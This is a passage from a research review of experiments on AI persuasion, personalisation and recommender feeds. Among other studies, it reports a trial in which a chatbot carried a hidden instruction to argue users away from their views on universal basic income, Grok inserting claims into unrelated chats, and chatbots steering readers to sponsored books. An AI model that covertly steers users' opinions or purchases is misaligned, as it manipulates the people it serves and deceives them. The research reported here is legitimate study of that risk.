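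This is weak evidence against personalisation in general. The assistant announced that it was using the person's background, which may have seemed odd or calculating, and it did not choose different arguments for different people. The personal analogies also made its answers about 21 words longer. When the researchers adjusted for length and readability, the separate effects of warmth and background were no longer significant.

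Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, used data that people did not know they were giving. Twenty-four participants wearing virtual-reality headsets each had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against their opinions. In two of the conversations, the model received measurements of how much their heart rate and pupil size varied during each turn. Before the participants learned about this, they rated the model 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the measurements. Across all the conversations, their opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the model's position when it had the measurements (margin of error 0.06 to 1.07). They moved towards it in 25 of 47 conversations with the measurements and 12 of 46 without.

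These are large effects, but the signals may not have caused them. Whenever the model received signals, it also received instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. In a preliminary test, judges saw emotional adaptation in 251 of 252 comparisons when the model had both, 38 when it had only the instructions and 7 when it had only the signals. The main experiment did not test a version with only the instructions, or one with another person's heartbeat, which would be the equivalent of a falsely tailored message. The chatbot also asked fewer questions when it had the signals, and a more assertive style might persuade people regardless of their heart rate.

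The results side by side are in different units, so the rows show direction and certainty better than relative size:

| Experiment | What the persuader knew | Outcome | Tailored minus generic | Tailored minus falsely tailored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and Margetts | One to nine background facts | Support for a policy | −1.4 points (not significant) | +1.7 points (not significant) |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Opinions and reasons, sometimes with nine background facts | Agreement with a statement | +0.4 points | Not tested |
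| Matz and colleagues, Rome trip | One personality trait | Price people said they would pay | +$117 (0.24 standard deviations) | Not tested |
| Matz and colleagues, sneakers | One personality trait | Price people said they would pay | +$5 (0.17 standard deviations, not significant) | Not tested |
| Caffier and colleagues, first study | Age, gender, politics, religiosity | Share of the money donated | No significant difference | +3.8 points |
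| Caffier and colleagues, second study | Age, gender, politics, religiosity | Share of the money donated | +7.2 points | +8.3 points |
| Yazan and colleagues, neutral tone | Work, studies, hobbies | Loss of confidence in experts | −7.1 points | Not tested |
| Wei and colleagues | Heart rate and pupil size | Change of opinion on a seven-point scale | +0.57 points (with extra instructions) | Not tested |

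### Why the results conflict

It's unclear whether the results differ because tailoring works for products but not for politics. The clearest successes involve a holiday and charitable donations, while the largest political experiment found very little effect. But the sneaker result shows that tailoring doesn't reliably work for products either. Matz and colleagues tested an iPhone advertisement and a speech on climate change with the same 320 people, and the benefit of a match was about the same for both (0.25 and 0.23 in standardised units), though the test had no generic messages. None of these experiments has measured the gain over a generic message for both products and politics using the same people and method.

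Another possible explanation is that a single message gives a persuader too little opportunity to use personal data, but short conversations do not seem to make tailoring much more powerful. Hackenburg and colleagues used conversations averaging seven turns, and personal data still added less than 1 point. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, most of the AI messages and conversations changed people's attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, but neither microtargeting nor conversation was demonstrably more persuasive than one generic message.

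Generic messages may also be so good that they leave little room for improvement. Hackenburg and Margetts's results seem to fit this explanation, since tailoring did worst on the two issues where the generic message was strongest. On sanctions against China, the generic message raised support by 11.94 points and the tailored ones by 7.29. On digital privacy, the generic message raised support by 6.37 points and the tailored ones by 8.02, though that difference was not significant. But four issues are very few, and chance alone tends to produce such a pattern, because a generic message that looks stronger than it is by luck also makes tailoring look worse by comparison. A proper test would deliberately vary the quality of the generic message. Hackenburg and colleagues come closest, because they used models and instructions of very different persuasiveness. The gain from personal data was similar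 in all their studies, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

How the persuader learns what works may matter more. Tappin and colleagues measured how different kinds of people responded to each advertisement and found a sizeable advantage for targeting. In most of the other experiments, a language model had to guess what would appeal to someone such as a religious woman of 50. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the model may fall back on stereotypes. A large platform could instead measure responses by randomly varying who receives a message. It could also use the data to decide whom to approach at all, which experiments that give every participant a persuasive message do not test. The idea that measuring responses gives targeting its advantage is plausible but untested, because no experiment described here has directly compared tailoring based on measurement with tailoring based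 on guesses.

The remaining explanation is that the profiles contained too little information. Hackenburg and Margetts found that each additional fact about a person added only 0.13 points, which was not statistically significant, and Tappin and colleagues found no benefit from using more than one attribute. These studies test the explanation directly, but they only compare one fact with a handful. The persuaders in these experiments never had years of purchase records or the kind of personal memories that ChatGPT stores.

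More data would help only if the model used it well. When Matz and colleagues gave ChatGPT a full personality profile in early trials, it wrote one sentence for each trait, so they used a single trait instead. That was GPT-3.5, and newer models can probably do better. A real company's data would also contain more errors than the questionnaires in these experiments, and errors can make messages less persuasive. In Caffier and colleagues' second study, GPT-4.5's posts for the wrong kind of reader scored 4.55 for persuasiveness, well below the 4.94 for its generic posts. A real profile, though, would rarely be wrong about everything at once. A fair test of rich histories would need a system that collects information about the same people over time, as chatbots do in experiments lasting days or weeks.

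## Field experiments with chatbots used over days and weeks

Someone who uses the same chatbot every day may come to trust it, and the chatbot can draw on what she told it last week. It can also return to a subject many times, which may strengthen its influence or make people tired of it. People ordinarily choose what to talk about with a chatbot, but in the experiments described so far, the researchers chose the subject and paid everyone to discuss it.

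### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, let people choose. They built a chatbot service with web search and voice, running on DeepSeek V3.2 or Claude Sonnet 5, and invited registered voters in three American states to use it. People who already used another chatbot could bring along a file of their preferences. The experiment had four steps:

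1. For four weeks, participants got used to the service by doing paid tasks such as planning trips. Their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.
2. The researchers randomly divided 3,160 people into groups. For 1,422 of them, they added a hidden instruction about universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone without conditions. The chatbot was to argue against whatever view of UBI the person already held. The other 1,738 used an ordinary version.
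3. For eight weeks, participants talked to the chatbot about whatever they liked and earned $4 for each week with at least ten conversations.
4. In a final survey, 2,566 of the participants answered three questions about UBI. Next, about 510 of those who had used the ordinary version had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, while the rest discussed something unrelated. Nearly all of them then answered the questions again.

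The covert instruction let the chatbot raise universal basic income (UBI) at most once in a conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted naturally. For example, someone who asked for help with a budget after losing a job might see a remark about UBI near the end of the reply. The researchers picked UBI because few Americans have firm views on it and it is relevant to everyday questions about work and money.

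Eight weeks with the covert version moved people 0.034 standard deviations towards the chatbot's side, with a margin of error from 0 to 0.069, while the single open conversation moved them 0.36. On a five-point scale, these shifts are 0.05 and 0.49 points. When the researchers treated a question about paying every adult $1,500 a month as a vote, the open conversation shifted 21% of votes and the covert version 1%, which is not distinguishable from zero.

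Weekly surveys showed no sign of the covert effect growing. This is only weak evidence against Russell's argument that many small nudges add up, because people in the covert group had an average of just 1.2 conversations in which the chatbot clearly argued its assigned side.

### Why the covert version did so little

Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to come across UBI, but after five weeks only a third had. They then put an economics story at the top of the daily news digest and added home page buttons suggesting conversations about money. They made these changes for all groups to keep the comparison fair. By the end, 60% of the covert group had seen at least one mention of UBI.

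The average effect of such a campaign depends on how many people it reaches and how much it moves them:

$$\text{average effect} = \text{share reached} \times \text{effect on those reached}$$

The covert instruction raised the share of people who had seen an argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect of 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on the people it reached. If the chatbot had reached everyone, and the people it missed had responded like the others, the average effect would have roughly doubled, but the open conversation's effect would still have been about five times as large. So the weakness of the message explains more of the gap than how rarely the topic came up.

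| Persuasion | Shift in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Covert, everyone in the group | 0.034 |
| Covert, people the argument reached | 0.068 |
| Covert, people with a suitable conversation in the last 24 hours | 0.099 |
| Covert, on social media, in a paid discussion | 0.168 |
| The same, three weeks later | 0.101 |
| One open conversation, measured immediately | 0.36 |

One reason for the weakness is that the chatbot said little about UBI in the covert conversations. The sentences that mentioned it came to a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) suggests why length matters. In one-off conversations, its AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and raised nearly three times as much money for charity as professional canvassers. The advantage seemed to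 come from producing a lot of information quickly, so a two-sentence aside loses most of it. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length.

The open conversation also had an advantage in timing, because people answered the questions right after it, whereas a covert remark might be weeks old. The 0.099 in the table fits this explanation, though the people in that row may also differ from the rest in other ways. The researchers cancelled a survey planned for four weeks later because the covert effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of the open conversation's 0.36 effect lasted. In the large British study of political persuasion, about 40% of the effect remained after a month. At that rate, about 0.14 would have remained here, still four times the covert effect.

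The social media result comes from a side experiment during the first four weeks. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had a hidden instruction to argue to half of them that social media is good for mental health. It gave the other half a balanced account. The shift was 0.168 standard deviations, 0.101 three weeks later, and about 0.03 after nine weeks, when it was no longer statistically significant.

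This shows that covert persuasion can work when the subject is certain to come up. But the instruction was also much more forceful than the one about UBI. It told the chatbot to use the strongest arguments, leave out harms unless the user raised them, and steer web searches towards favourable sources. The larger effect therefore can't be attributed only to the certainty that the subject would come up.

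Velez and colleagues also tested whether people whose earlier conversations suggested more openings for the chatbot to bring up UBI changed their views more. The third of participants with the most openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, and the third with the fewest had 0.78, but the first group was no more persuaded. However, if every persuasive conversation had the same small effect, the two groups should have differed by only about 0.03 standard deviations, which is too little for an experiment of this size to detect.

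### Do one-off experiments overstate the risk?

Velez and colleagues conclude that one-off experiments probably overstate the danger that persuasive chatbots pose to democracies. Others had already suspected this. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argued that persuasive ability may be hard to turn into real influence. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reasons that if these systems worked outside studies, the results should already be visible, because every campaign and intelligence agency can now use them. That argument is less convincing for covert persuasion, which is designed to be hard to see.

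The conclusion seems right for a single political issue. On the researchers' service, abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations, immigration in 0.3% and the midterm elections in 0.7%. A chatbot that brings up such subjects unprompted is easy to catch, as Grok was in 2025 when it began inserting claims about South Africa into unrelated conversations. Even the restrained UBI version reduced people's willingness to keep using the service by 0.113 standard deviations, over three times its effect on their views. It did not measurably reduce their trust in the service or the number of messages they sent.

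However, openings were more common than the 60% figure suggests. According to one of the researchers' classifiers, people in the covert group had about 18 conversations each in which the chatbot could have raised UBI, and it did so in 11% of them. A less cautious company could have had its chatbot raise the subject several times as often, at a greater risk of annoying its users. The experiment measured the effect of one careful instruction, which may be well below the largest effect a company could achieve.

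The argument from scarcity also fails when the user raises the subject. Someone who asks a chatbot which book to buy wants a recommendation, so the chatbot can steer her choice simply by answering. In that situation, chatbots that used persuasion got 61% of readers to pick a sponsored book. A chatbot can also steer by leaving an option out or describing it without enthusiasm, which would be harder to notice than a remark about UBI.

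People also bring up household money themselves. In *What Would Jeeves Do?* (Gorodnichenko and Heil, 2026), a study of about 4,000 Americans, some participants talked to an AI assistant about inflation for up to five minutes. They mostly asked about their own budgets, and the assistant usually advised them to cut back. The advice changed how their inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but left their understanding of economics largely unchanged. People can evidently act on a chatbot's advice without changing their minds about much, so an opinion survey might miss the effect.

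None of this shows that covert steering would be powerful in shopping, health or personal relationships over several weeks. Having an opportunity to steer people doesn't guarantee success, as the laboratory results on health supplements showed, and people may check advice more carefully when they have to live with the result. But the UBI experiment offers little reassurance about those subjects, because they don't present the obstacle that kept 40% of its users from ever seeing the message.

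### Five days of relationship advice

Personal relationships are among the subjects on which people ask chatbots for advice. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, had 992 people discuss theirs with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions:

- **No personalisation.** The chatbot started afresh every day.
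- **Memory.** It received a summary of the person's earlier conversations.
- **Survey.** It received a description of the person, based on a long questionnaire about personality, values, work and recent life events.

Both personalised versions had instructions to use this information subtly. No version had a hidden goal, so the trial tests the effect of personalisation alone, not whether it helps a chatbot steer people toward such a goal.

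The table shows how much the daily measures rose with each additional session, in standard deviations. These standard deviations exclude lasting differences between people, which makes the numbers larger than they would be with ordinary standard deviations. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

| Measure | Rise per session without personalisation | Extra rise with memory | Extra rise with survey |
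|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot | 0.19* | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| Usefulness | 0.12* | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| How deep or intimate the conversation felt | 0.12* | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| Personal details in the person's messages | 0.13* | 0.08* | Not reported |
| Willingness to act on the day's advice | 0.08* | 0.02 | 0.05* |

Most of the change happened whether or not the chatbot knew anything about the person. Akbulut and colleagues attribute it to repeated exposure, which is plausible. But the assigned topics changed too, from an ideal relationship on the first day to an old hurt on the fourth, and this alone could have made people more open. The analysis also excluded people who dropped out, who may have liked the chatbot less.

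People using a chatbot with memory disclosed 3.34 personal details on average, compared with 3.04 without personalisation, but the difference narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple comparisons. They did not report that their conversations were more intimate. If the effect is real, a chatbot with memory gets more information for its user model without people noticing that they are revealing more.

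The effects on advice were mostly in the opposite direction. After the first session, people with either personalised version were less willing to act on the advice, by 0.35 standard deviations with memory and 0.41 with the survey. The memory version had no stored information about users on the first day, so personal data can't have caused the drop for that version. The instructions on how to personalise, which were the same for both versions, may have made the advice worse or the tone odd. The gap for the survey version shrank by about half over the five days.

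At the end, people in both personalised groups also rated seeking advice from chatbots as less acceptable, by 0.23 standard deviations with memory and 0.16 with the survey. People in the survey group were 0.29 standard deviations more comfortable asking an expert for advice than people without personalisation. The researchers report that comfort with asking other people fell in the memory and unpersonalised groups but not in the survey group. They suggest that a chatbot personalised with a survey seems more like a machine, and so less like a replacement for a friend.

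A final task tested overreliance by offering people ten possible and ten impossible uses for a paperclip. Personalisation did not make them accept more of the impossible uses. People who had used the memory version accepted, on average, about 0.5 more of the possible uses, but this was one of many comparisons, and the researchers did not correct for multiple testing.

### Four weeks with a warm chatbot

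*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial that mainly varied the chatbot's manner, with personalisation as a secondary factor. Over four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to a version of Llama 3.1 70B for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers made it warmer or colder with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal calculations while it writes. They used five settings, from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (very eager for a relationship). Users could not undo the setting by asking the chatbot to behave differently.

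The trial also varied the topic (personal matters or British politics) and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. The effects below are in points on scales from 0 to 100.

People found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Yet people who had used a warm version were 6.04 points sadder when the week's conversations ended. After four weeks, they also rated themselves 5.83 points more likely to seek companionship from an AI in future, controlling for their initial ratings. In a separate trial of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, warmth made no significant difference to this rating a month later.

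The change in intentions is the closest any of these chatbot trials came to measuring a shift in preferences. It happened even though nobody had instructed the chatbot to create demand for companionship. The measure was what participants said they would do, not what they later did, and nobody asked them whether they welcomed the change. Four weeks with a warm chatbot made no detectable difference to participants' emotional or social health.

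Kirk and colleagues point out that developers usually train chatbots on ratings from single conversations, when warmth is most appealing. Training on longer-term behaviour would not necessarily correct this. If warm chatbots make people want more AI companionship, a system rewarded for return visits over several months might favour warmth even more, although people had come to enjoy it less.

The chatbot's memory affected people much less than its warmth did. Memory had no significant effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the chatbot, or on their health. It moved their view of the chatbot from tool towards friend by 2.98 points, compared with 14.48 for warmth, and raised their rating of how conscious AI seems by 4.53 points. People did notice the memory, rating it at 83.6 when it was there and 33.0 when it was not. Among versions without memory, people rated the warm ones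 13.2 points more personalised than the cold ones, so a friendly manner can make people feel somewhat known even when the chatbot has no data about them.

The subject of conversation also mattered more than memory did. Reliance, meaning wanting to consult the chatbot between sessions and acting on what it said, was 8.61 points higher among people who discussed personal matters than among those who discussed politics. The gap grew from 7.21 points in the first week to 10.06 in the fourth. This supports the suspicion that experiments with political conversations are a poor guide to conversations about subjects closer to people's lives.

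### A chatbot that learns from one person

In all three trials, the researchers decided in advance how the chatbot would treat people. Velez and colleagues kept their instruction the same for all eight weeks. The versions with memory collected facts about each person, but they had no objective to use those facts for and did not learn which of their replies had worked. No trial tested the most worrying use of personal data, a system trained for months on one person's responses. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that training on a user's data could have different effects from adding a summary to the prompt.

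A direct test would give two groups the same chatbot with the same records and the same objective, such as sales. For one group, the chatbot would also adapt to each person's reactions. The researchers would measure people's preferences before the test and again some time after they stopped using the chatbot.

Such a trial might have to be long. In the online shop example, detecting the 15-point effect of a friendly chat required about 200 customers. A chatbot learning from only one person would need about 200 conversations with her. At ten a week, that would take 20 weeks, more than twice as long as the UBI trial. A company could shorten this considerably by starting from what had worked on similar customers, or by learning from signals more frequent than purchases, such as how long the customer keeps talking.

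## Field experiments and audits of recommender systems

Sceptics of Russell's argument accept that feeds change what people click on, but doubt that this shows a change in what people want. Someone may watch a new channel because it suits tastes she already had, or open a video app every night out of habit without liking the videos more than before. The sceptics would say her preferences had changed only if she would now choose differently given the same options and the same information.

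Experiments on real feeds don't quite meet this standard. They measure what people see and do and, through surveys, what they think, usually about politics. Political opinions are an imperfect substitute for preferences. Someone who says the government should put immigration before health care is stating a preference, but her opinion of a criminal investigation may depend mostly on what she has read about it.

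### What people engage with and what they say they want

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* studied 806 American users of Twitter (now X) in February 2023. It compared the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each user with the ten newest tweets from accounts they followed. Participants rated all the tweets in a shuffled order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one. The table shows how the engagement-based tweets differed from the newest ones, in standard deviations.

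| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of the political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side after reading | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

Users therefore slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, and disliked them only for political content. Twitter had found in its own experiments that the ranking made people spend more time on the service, so an operator that looked only at time spent would have seen a clear improvement where users reported hardly any.

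The researchers also built a third feed from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that each user most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-based feed, mainly because it dropped tweets from the other political side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common in both feeds. Giving people what they say they want may therefore make their feeds more one-sided, although a platform choosing from millions of tweets might find civil ones from the other side that they would accept.

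The audit captured each feed at a single moment, so it can't show whether anyone's preferences changed. It may also understate the algorithm's influence, because people often follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them, and tweets from those accounts then appear in the chronological feed too.

The experiment mentioned earlier, in which most participants set binding limits on their screen time, is further evidence of a gap between people's use and their wishes. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, the economists who ran it, also report in *Digital Addiction* (2022) that participants paid to use social media less for a while continued to use it less after the payments stopped. They conclude that social media is habit-forming, and estimate from an economic model that self-control problems cause 31% of its use.

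A habit of this kind changes what someone feels like doing beyond a single evening. But the experiment varied how much people used social media, not how the software ranked posts. It therefore can't show how much of the habit comes from the recommender, since a chronological feed of friends' news might also be habit-forming.

### Switching the algorithm off: Facebook and Instagram

During the 2020 US presidential election, a team of academics and Meta employees altered the feeds of consenting users for three months. UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* (2023) describes three experiments, which replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one, removed reshared posts, or demoted posts from like-minded sources.

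*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment with chronological feeds, and *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) summarises its results. People with chronological feeds spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram, and some spent more on TikTok and YouTube. On Facebook, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while the share of uncivil posts fell by almost half. But the two groups did not differ significantly in their views on issues, their hostility towards the other party, their knowledge of the election or their turnout.

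Removing reshared posts had less effect on behaviour. According to Iyer, the control group spent 73% more time on Facebook than the average American user, and the group without reshares spent 64% more, or about 5% less time than the control group. The group without reshares saw less political news, and again there was no significant difference in polarisation.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) describes the third experiment, with 23,377 users. Posts from friends, pages and groups with the user's own political leaning made up 53.7% of the control group's feeds and 36.2% of the treatment group's. None of eight measures of attitudes changed detectably, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more.

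People in the treatment group engaged with fewer like-minded posts in total, but were more likely to engage with each one they saw. This suggests that their taste for such posts didn't depend on the feed, because three months of seeing fewer of them should otherwise have weakened it. However, the demotion may have left them with the posts they cared about most, which would also explain the higher rate.

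These results are reassuring about a three-month change to one person's feed, but they are less informative about politics than they seem. Political content was only 6.9% of what the median Facebook user saw, so changing a third of someone's feed may hardly change the political content they read. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn From the First Studies* adds that a chronological feed is a poor baseline for judging an algorithm, since a feed of only friends' original posts would probably have given different results. It also notes that short-term changes to a product rarely affect survey measures of stable attitudes.

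Meta's involvement is another concern. The academics had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block publication. Iyer reports that Michael Wagner, a professor whom the project had asked to assess its rigour, called the studies rigorous and carefully checked but said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

The most important limitation is that the participants had used ranked feeds for years, so the algorithm could already have influenced which pages they followed and what they believed. Turning it off for three months tests whether such effects wear off in that time, not whether they ever occurred.

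### Switching the algorithm on: X

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the effects of switching the algorithmic feed on and of switching it off. In 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, and 24% of the participants had been using the chronological one. Working without X's cooperation, the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. A total of 4,965 active American users completed the experiment, and about 85% said they had mostly or always used the assigned feed.

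The table compares people who switched with people who started on the same feed and stayed there. The figures are in percentage points. All the effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off are.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritised issues important to Republicans | +4.7 | +0.9 |
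| Considered the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Held a negative view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index of all the questions about policy and current events (margin of error 0.04 to 0.21). Switching it off did not move them back. Judging by the published p-value, any reversal was probably smaller than 0.03 standard deviations. Neither switch affected which party people supported or how hostile they felt towards the other party. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that political identities may take much longer than a few weeks to change.

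Gauthier and colleagues also collected the first hundred posts that some participants would see on each feed. The algorithm cut the share of posts from news organisations from 27% to 11% and raised the share from political activists from 22% to 27%. It also promoted conservative posts more than liberal ones. People who switched to the algorithmic feed were more likely to start following conservative activists. If they had then viewed a chronological feed, it would have contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

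Turning an algorithm off has little effect, possibly because people still follow and read the accounts it led them to. The Facebook and Instagram results fit this explanation, although nobody has tested what happens when someone on those services gets a ranked feed for the first time.

Another possible explanation for the asymmetry is that the two groups reacted differently to the same posts. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more interested in news than the rest. The asymmetry remained when the researchers adjusted for such differences, but they could not adjust for unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control.

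The shift in X users' policy priorities is the best evidence in this section that a deployed feed can change what people want. However, their values may have stayed the same while the information they saw changed, because the algorithm replaced news reports with activists' posts. The experiment can't separate these possibilities. It also measured opinions while people were still on their assigned feeds, so there is only indirect evidence that the new opinions would last after the algorithm was gone.

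*Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier comparison of the same two feeds, also found that the algorithm showed people less news. Users' behaviour changed more than their perceptions, and the paper concluded that attitudes are relatively resistant to changes in a feed. It also suggested that the algorithm might have a moderating effect on the news that people did see. This is hard to reconcile with the later finding about activists unless news posts and activists' posts are considered separately.

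### Moving hostile posts up and down

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed one part of X's feed ranking and left the rest as it was. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans used X with a browser extension that could reorder posts before they appeared. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility towards the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts with at least four of them.

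The extension made no changes for three days. For the next week, it moved flagged posts far down some participants' feeds and added such posts to other participants' feeds. Each group had its own control group with unaltered feeds. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Change in exposure | −91% | +23% |
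| Feelings towards the other party, day after the experiment | +2.1 degrees | −2.5 degrees |
| Anger while scrolling (0 to 100) | −5.1 points | +5.1 points |
| Sadness while scrolling (0 to 100) | −3.7 points | +4.4 points |
| Time spent, likes and reposts | No significant change | No significant change |

The effects on feelings towards the other party were only just statistically significant, with margins of error of about 2 degrees either way. The two groups' feelings shifted by similar amounts in opposite directions, even though one group's exposure changed four times as much as the other's. If every hostile post had the same effect, the group with the larger change in exposure would be expected to shift more. The wide margins could explain why it didn't, as could the fact that the added posts came from other participants' feeds and agreed with the reader's politics. The differences in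 anger and sadness had disappeared by the final survey.

Almost three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were unlikely to be giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

Facebook's chronological feed also contained much less incivility, but it did not reduce hostility between the parties, perhaps partly because it changed too many things at once. UT Austin reports that the feed increased political and untrustworthy content, which could have cancelled out any benefit. Piccardi and colleagues, by contrast, changed only the posts they suspected of doing harm.

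They found that flagged posts got no more engagement than other political posts, so a system that maximises engagement had no obvious reason to prefer them. But political posts got more engagement than other posts, so such a system would probably promote the hostile ones along with the rest. Any increase in people's hostility would then be a side effect of maximising engagement.

However, the experiment was too small to rule out that hostile posts benefit the platform. People who saw more hostile posts reposted 1.07% of what they saw, compared with 0.52% in their control group. The difference was not statistically significant, but if real, a doubling of the repost rate would matter to a company.

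### Slow change and whole populations

Piccardi and colleagues estimate that a week of re-ranking to reduce hostile posts reversed about three years of the long decline in Americans' feelings towards the other party. That decline is 2.1 degrees in three years, or about 0.7 degrees a year. Even a feed that caused the entire decline would cool feelings by less than 0.2 degrees in three months, which is far too little for any of these experiments to detect.

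An experiment lasting a few months, however large, therefore can't settle whether ten years of ranked feeds have changed people. This isn't evidence that such a slow effect exists, and feeds can't be the only cause of the decline, because it began decades before social media.

Experiments that alter individual feeds can also miss effects that reach everyone. In a hypothetical example, an algorithm rewards hostile posts, and writers respond by making 20% of their posts hostile instead of 10%. If researchers move one reader to a chronological feed, she still reads the same writers, so 20% of the posts she sees are hostile. If the ranked feed shows 22%, the researchers will measure an effect of 2 percentage points, although the algorithm's full effect is 12.

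*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* points out that the 2020 experiments held fixed whatever effect the algorithms had already had on what people post. Iyer mentions a related problem, that people with chronological feeds still saw posts from friends whose own feeds were ranked. Both problems could have led the experiments to underestimate the algorithms' total effect on attitudes.

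One way round the problem is to model a change that applies to everyone, as *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) does for chronological feeds. In its model, the change reduces engagement by an average of 1.5 retweets per user and spreads users' attention more evenly over the accounts they already follow. The effect is unreliable, because engagement rises in about a third of the simulated cases. Users in the model also see only prominent accounts that they have retweeted before, so it can't represent how the algorithm on X introduced people to accounts they had not followed, which seems to have mattered most there.

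### Separating YouTube's choices from the viewer's

Critics have often accused YouTube of leading viewers towards political extremes. A record of what people watched can't settle the matter, because a viewer may have gone looking for extreme videos. Nor can an automated account that clicks on every suggestion, because no real person behaves like that. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, combined the two approaches:

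1. They took 125 viewing histories of 120 videos each from a panel that recorded Americans' desktop browsing. Of these, 93 came from people who watched a lot of far-right material and 32 from people who watched centrist material.
2. For each history, four automated accounts watched the first 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them.
3. One account then continued with the 60 videos that the real person had gone on to watch. The others followed simple rules. One always took the top suggestion in the sidebar, another picked at random from the sidebar, and another picked at random from the homepage.

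Every video had a score for how partisan its channel was. The researchers subtracted the average score of a rule-following account from that of the account that copied the real person:

$$\text{preference} = \text{partisanship of the person's own viewing} - \text{partisanship under the rule}$$

Under all three rules, YouTube's suggestions were less partisan than what the person watched. The difference was small for centrist viewers and larger for people who had watched more far-right material. The suggestions did not become more extreme as the session went on.

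This is good evidence against the idea that YouTube pushed passive viewers towards extremes in early 2023. It doesn't apply to the years before 2019, when YouTube made changes that it says reduced the time people spent on borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50% to 70%. The researchers also had no data from phones, and they compressed months of viewing into a few days.

Calling the difference a "preference" is more doubtful. The real people had been using YouTube with its recommendations and may have clicked on the few extreme suggestions among many moderate ones. Earlier recommendations might also have partly shaped their tastes. An automated account has no tastes that could change, so the method measures what YouTube offers to someone with a given history but does not measure how years of such offers affect a person.

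A second experiment tested how quickly YouTube's recommendations adapt when a viewer's habits change. Automated accounts watched 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist's. After about 30 more videos, the sidebar had almost stopped suggesting far-right material. The homepage also became neutral on average, but it still showed a few far-right videos after 90. A longer far-right history of 120 videos slowed the homepage's adaptation but not the sidebar's.

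A viewer who has lost interest in far-right videos can therefore change most of her recommendations fairly quickly by watching something else, which is evidence against strong lock-in. But watching 30 videos can take several evenings, and during that time the feed keeps recommending the far-right videos she is trying to give up.

### Barrier to exit on Amazon

In *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems* (2019), Rakova and Chowdhury proposed the "barrier to exit", a measure of effort based on how much activity it takes for a system to register that a user's preference for a category has changed. Rystrøm's *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023) applied this measure to Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018 to see whether leaving a category had become harder.

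The calculation starts with a user's revealed preference for a category $i$, such as thrillers, in period $t$:

$$c_t^i = \sum_{j} m_{tj}^i \, r_{tj}$$

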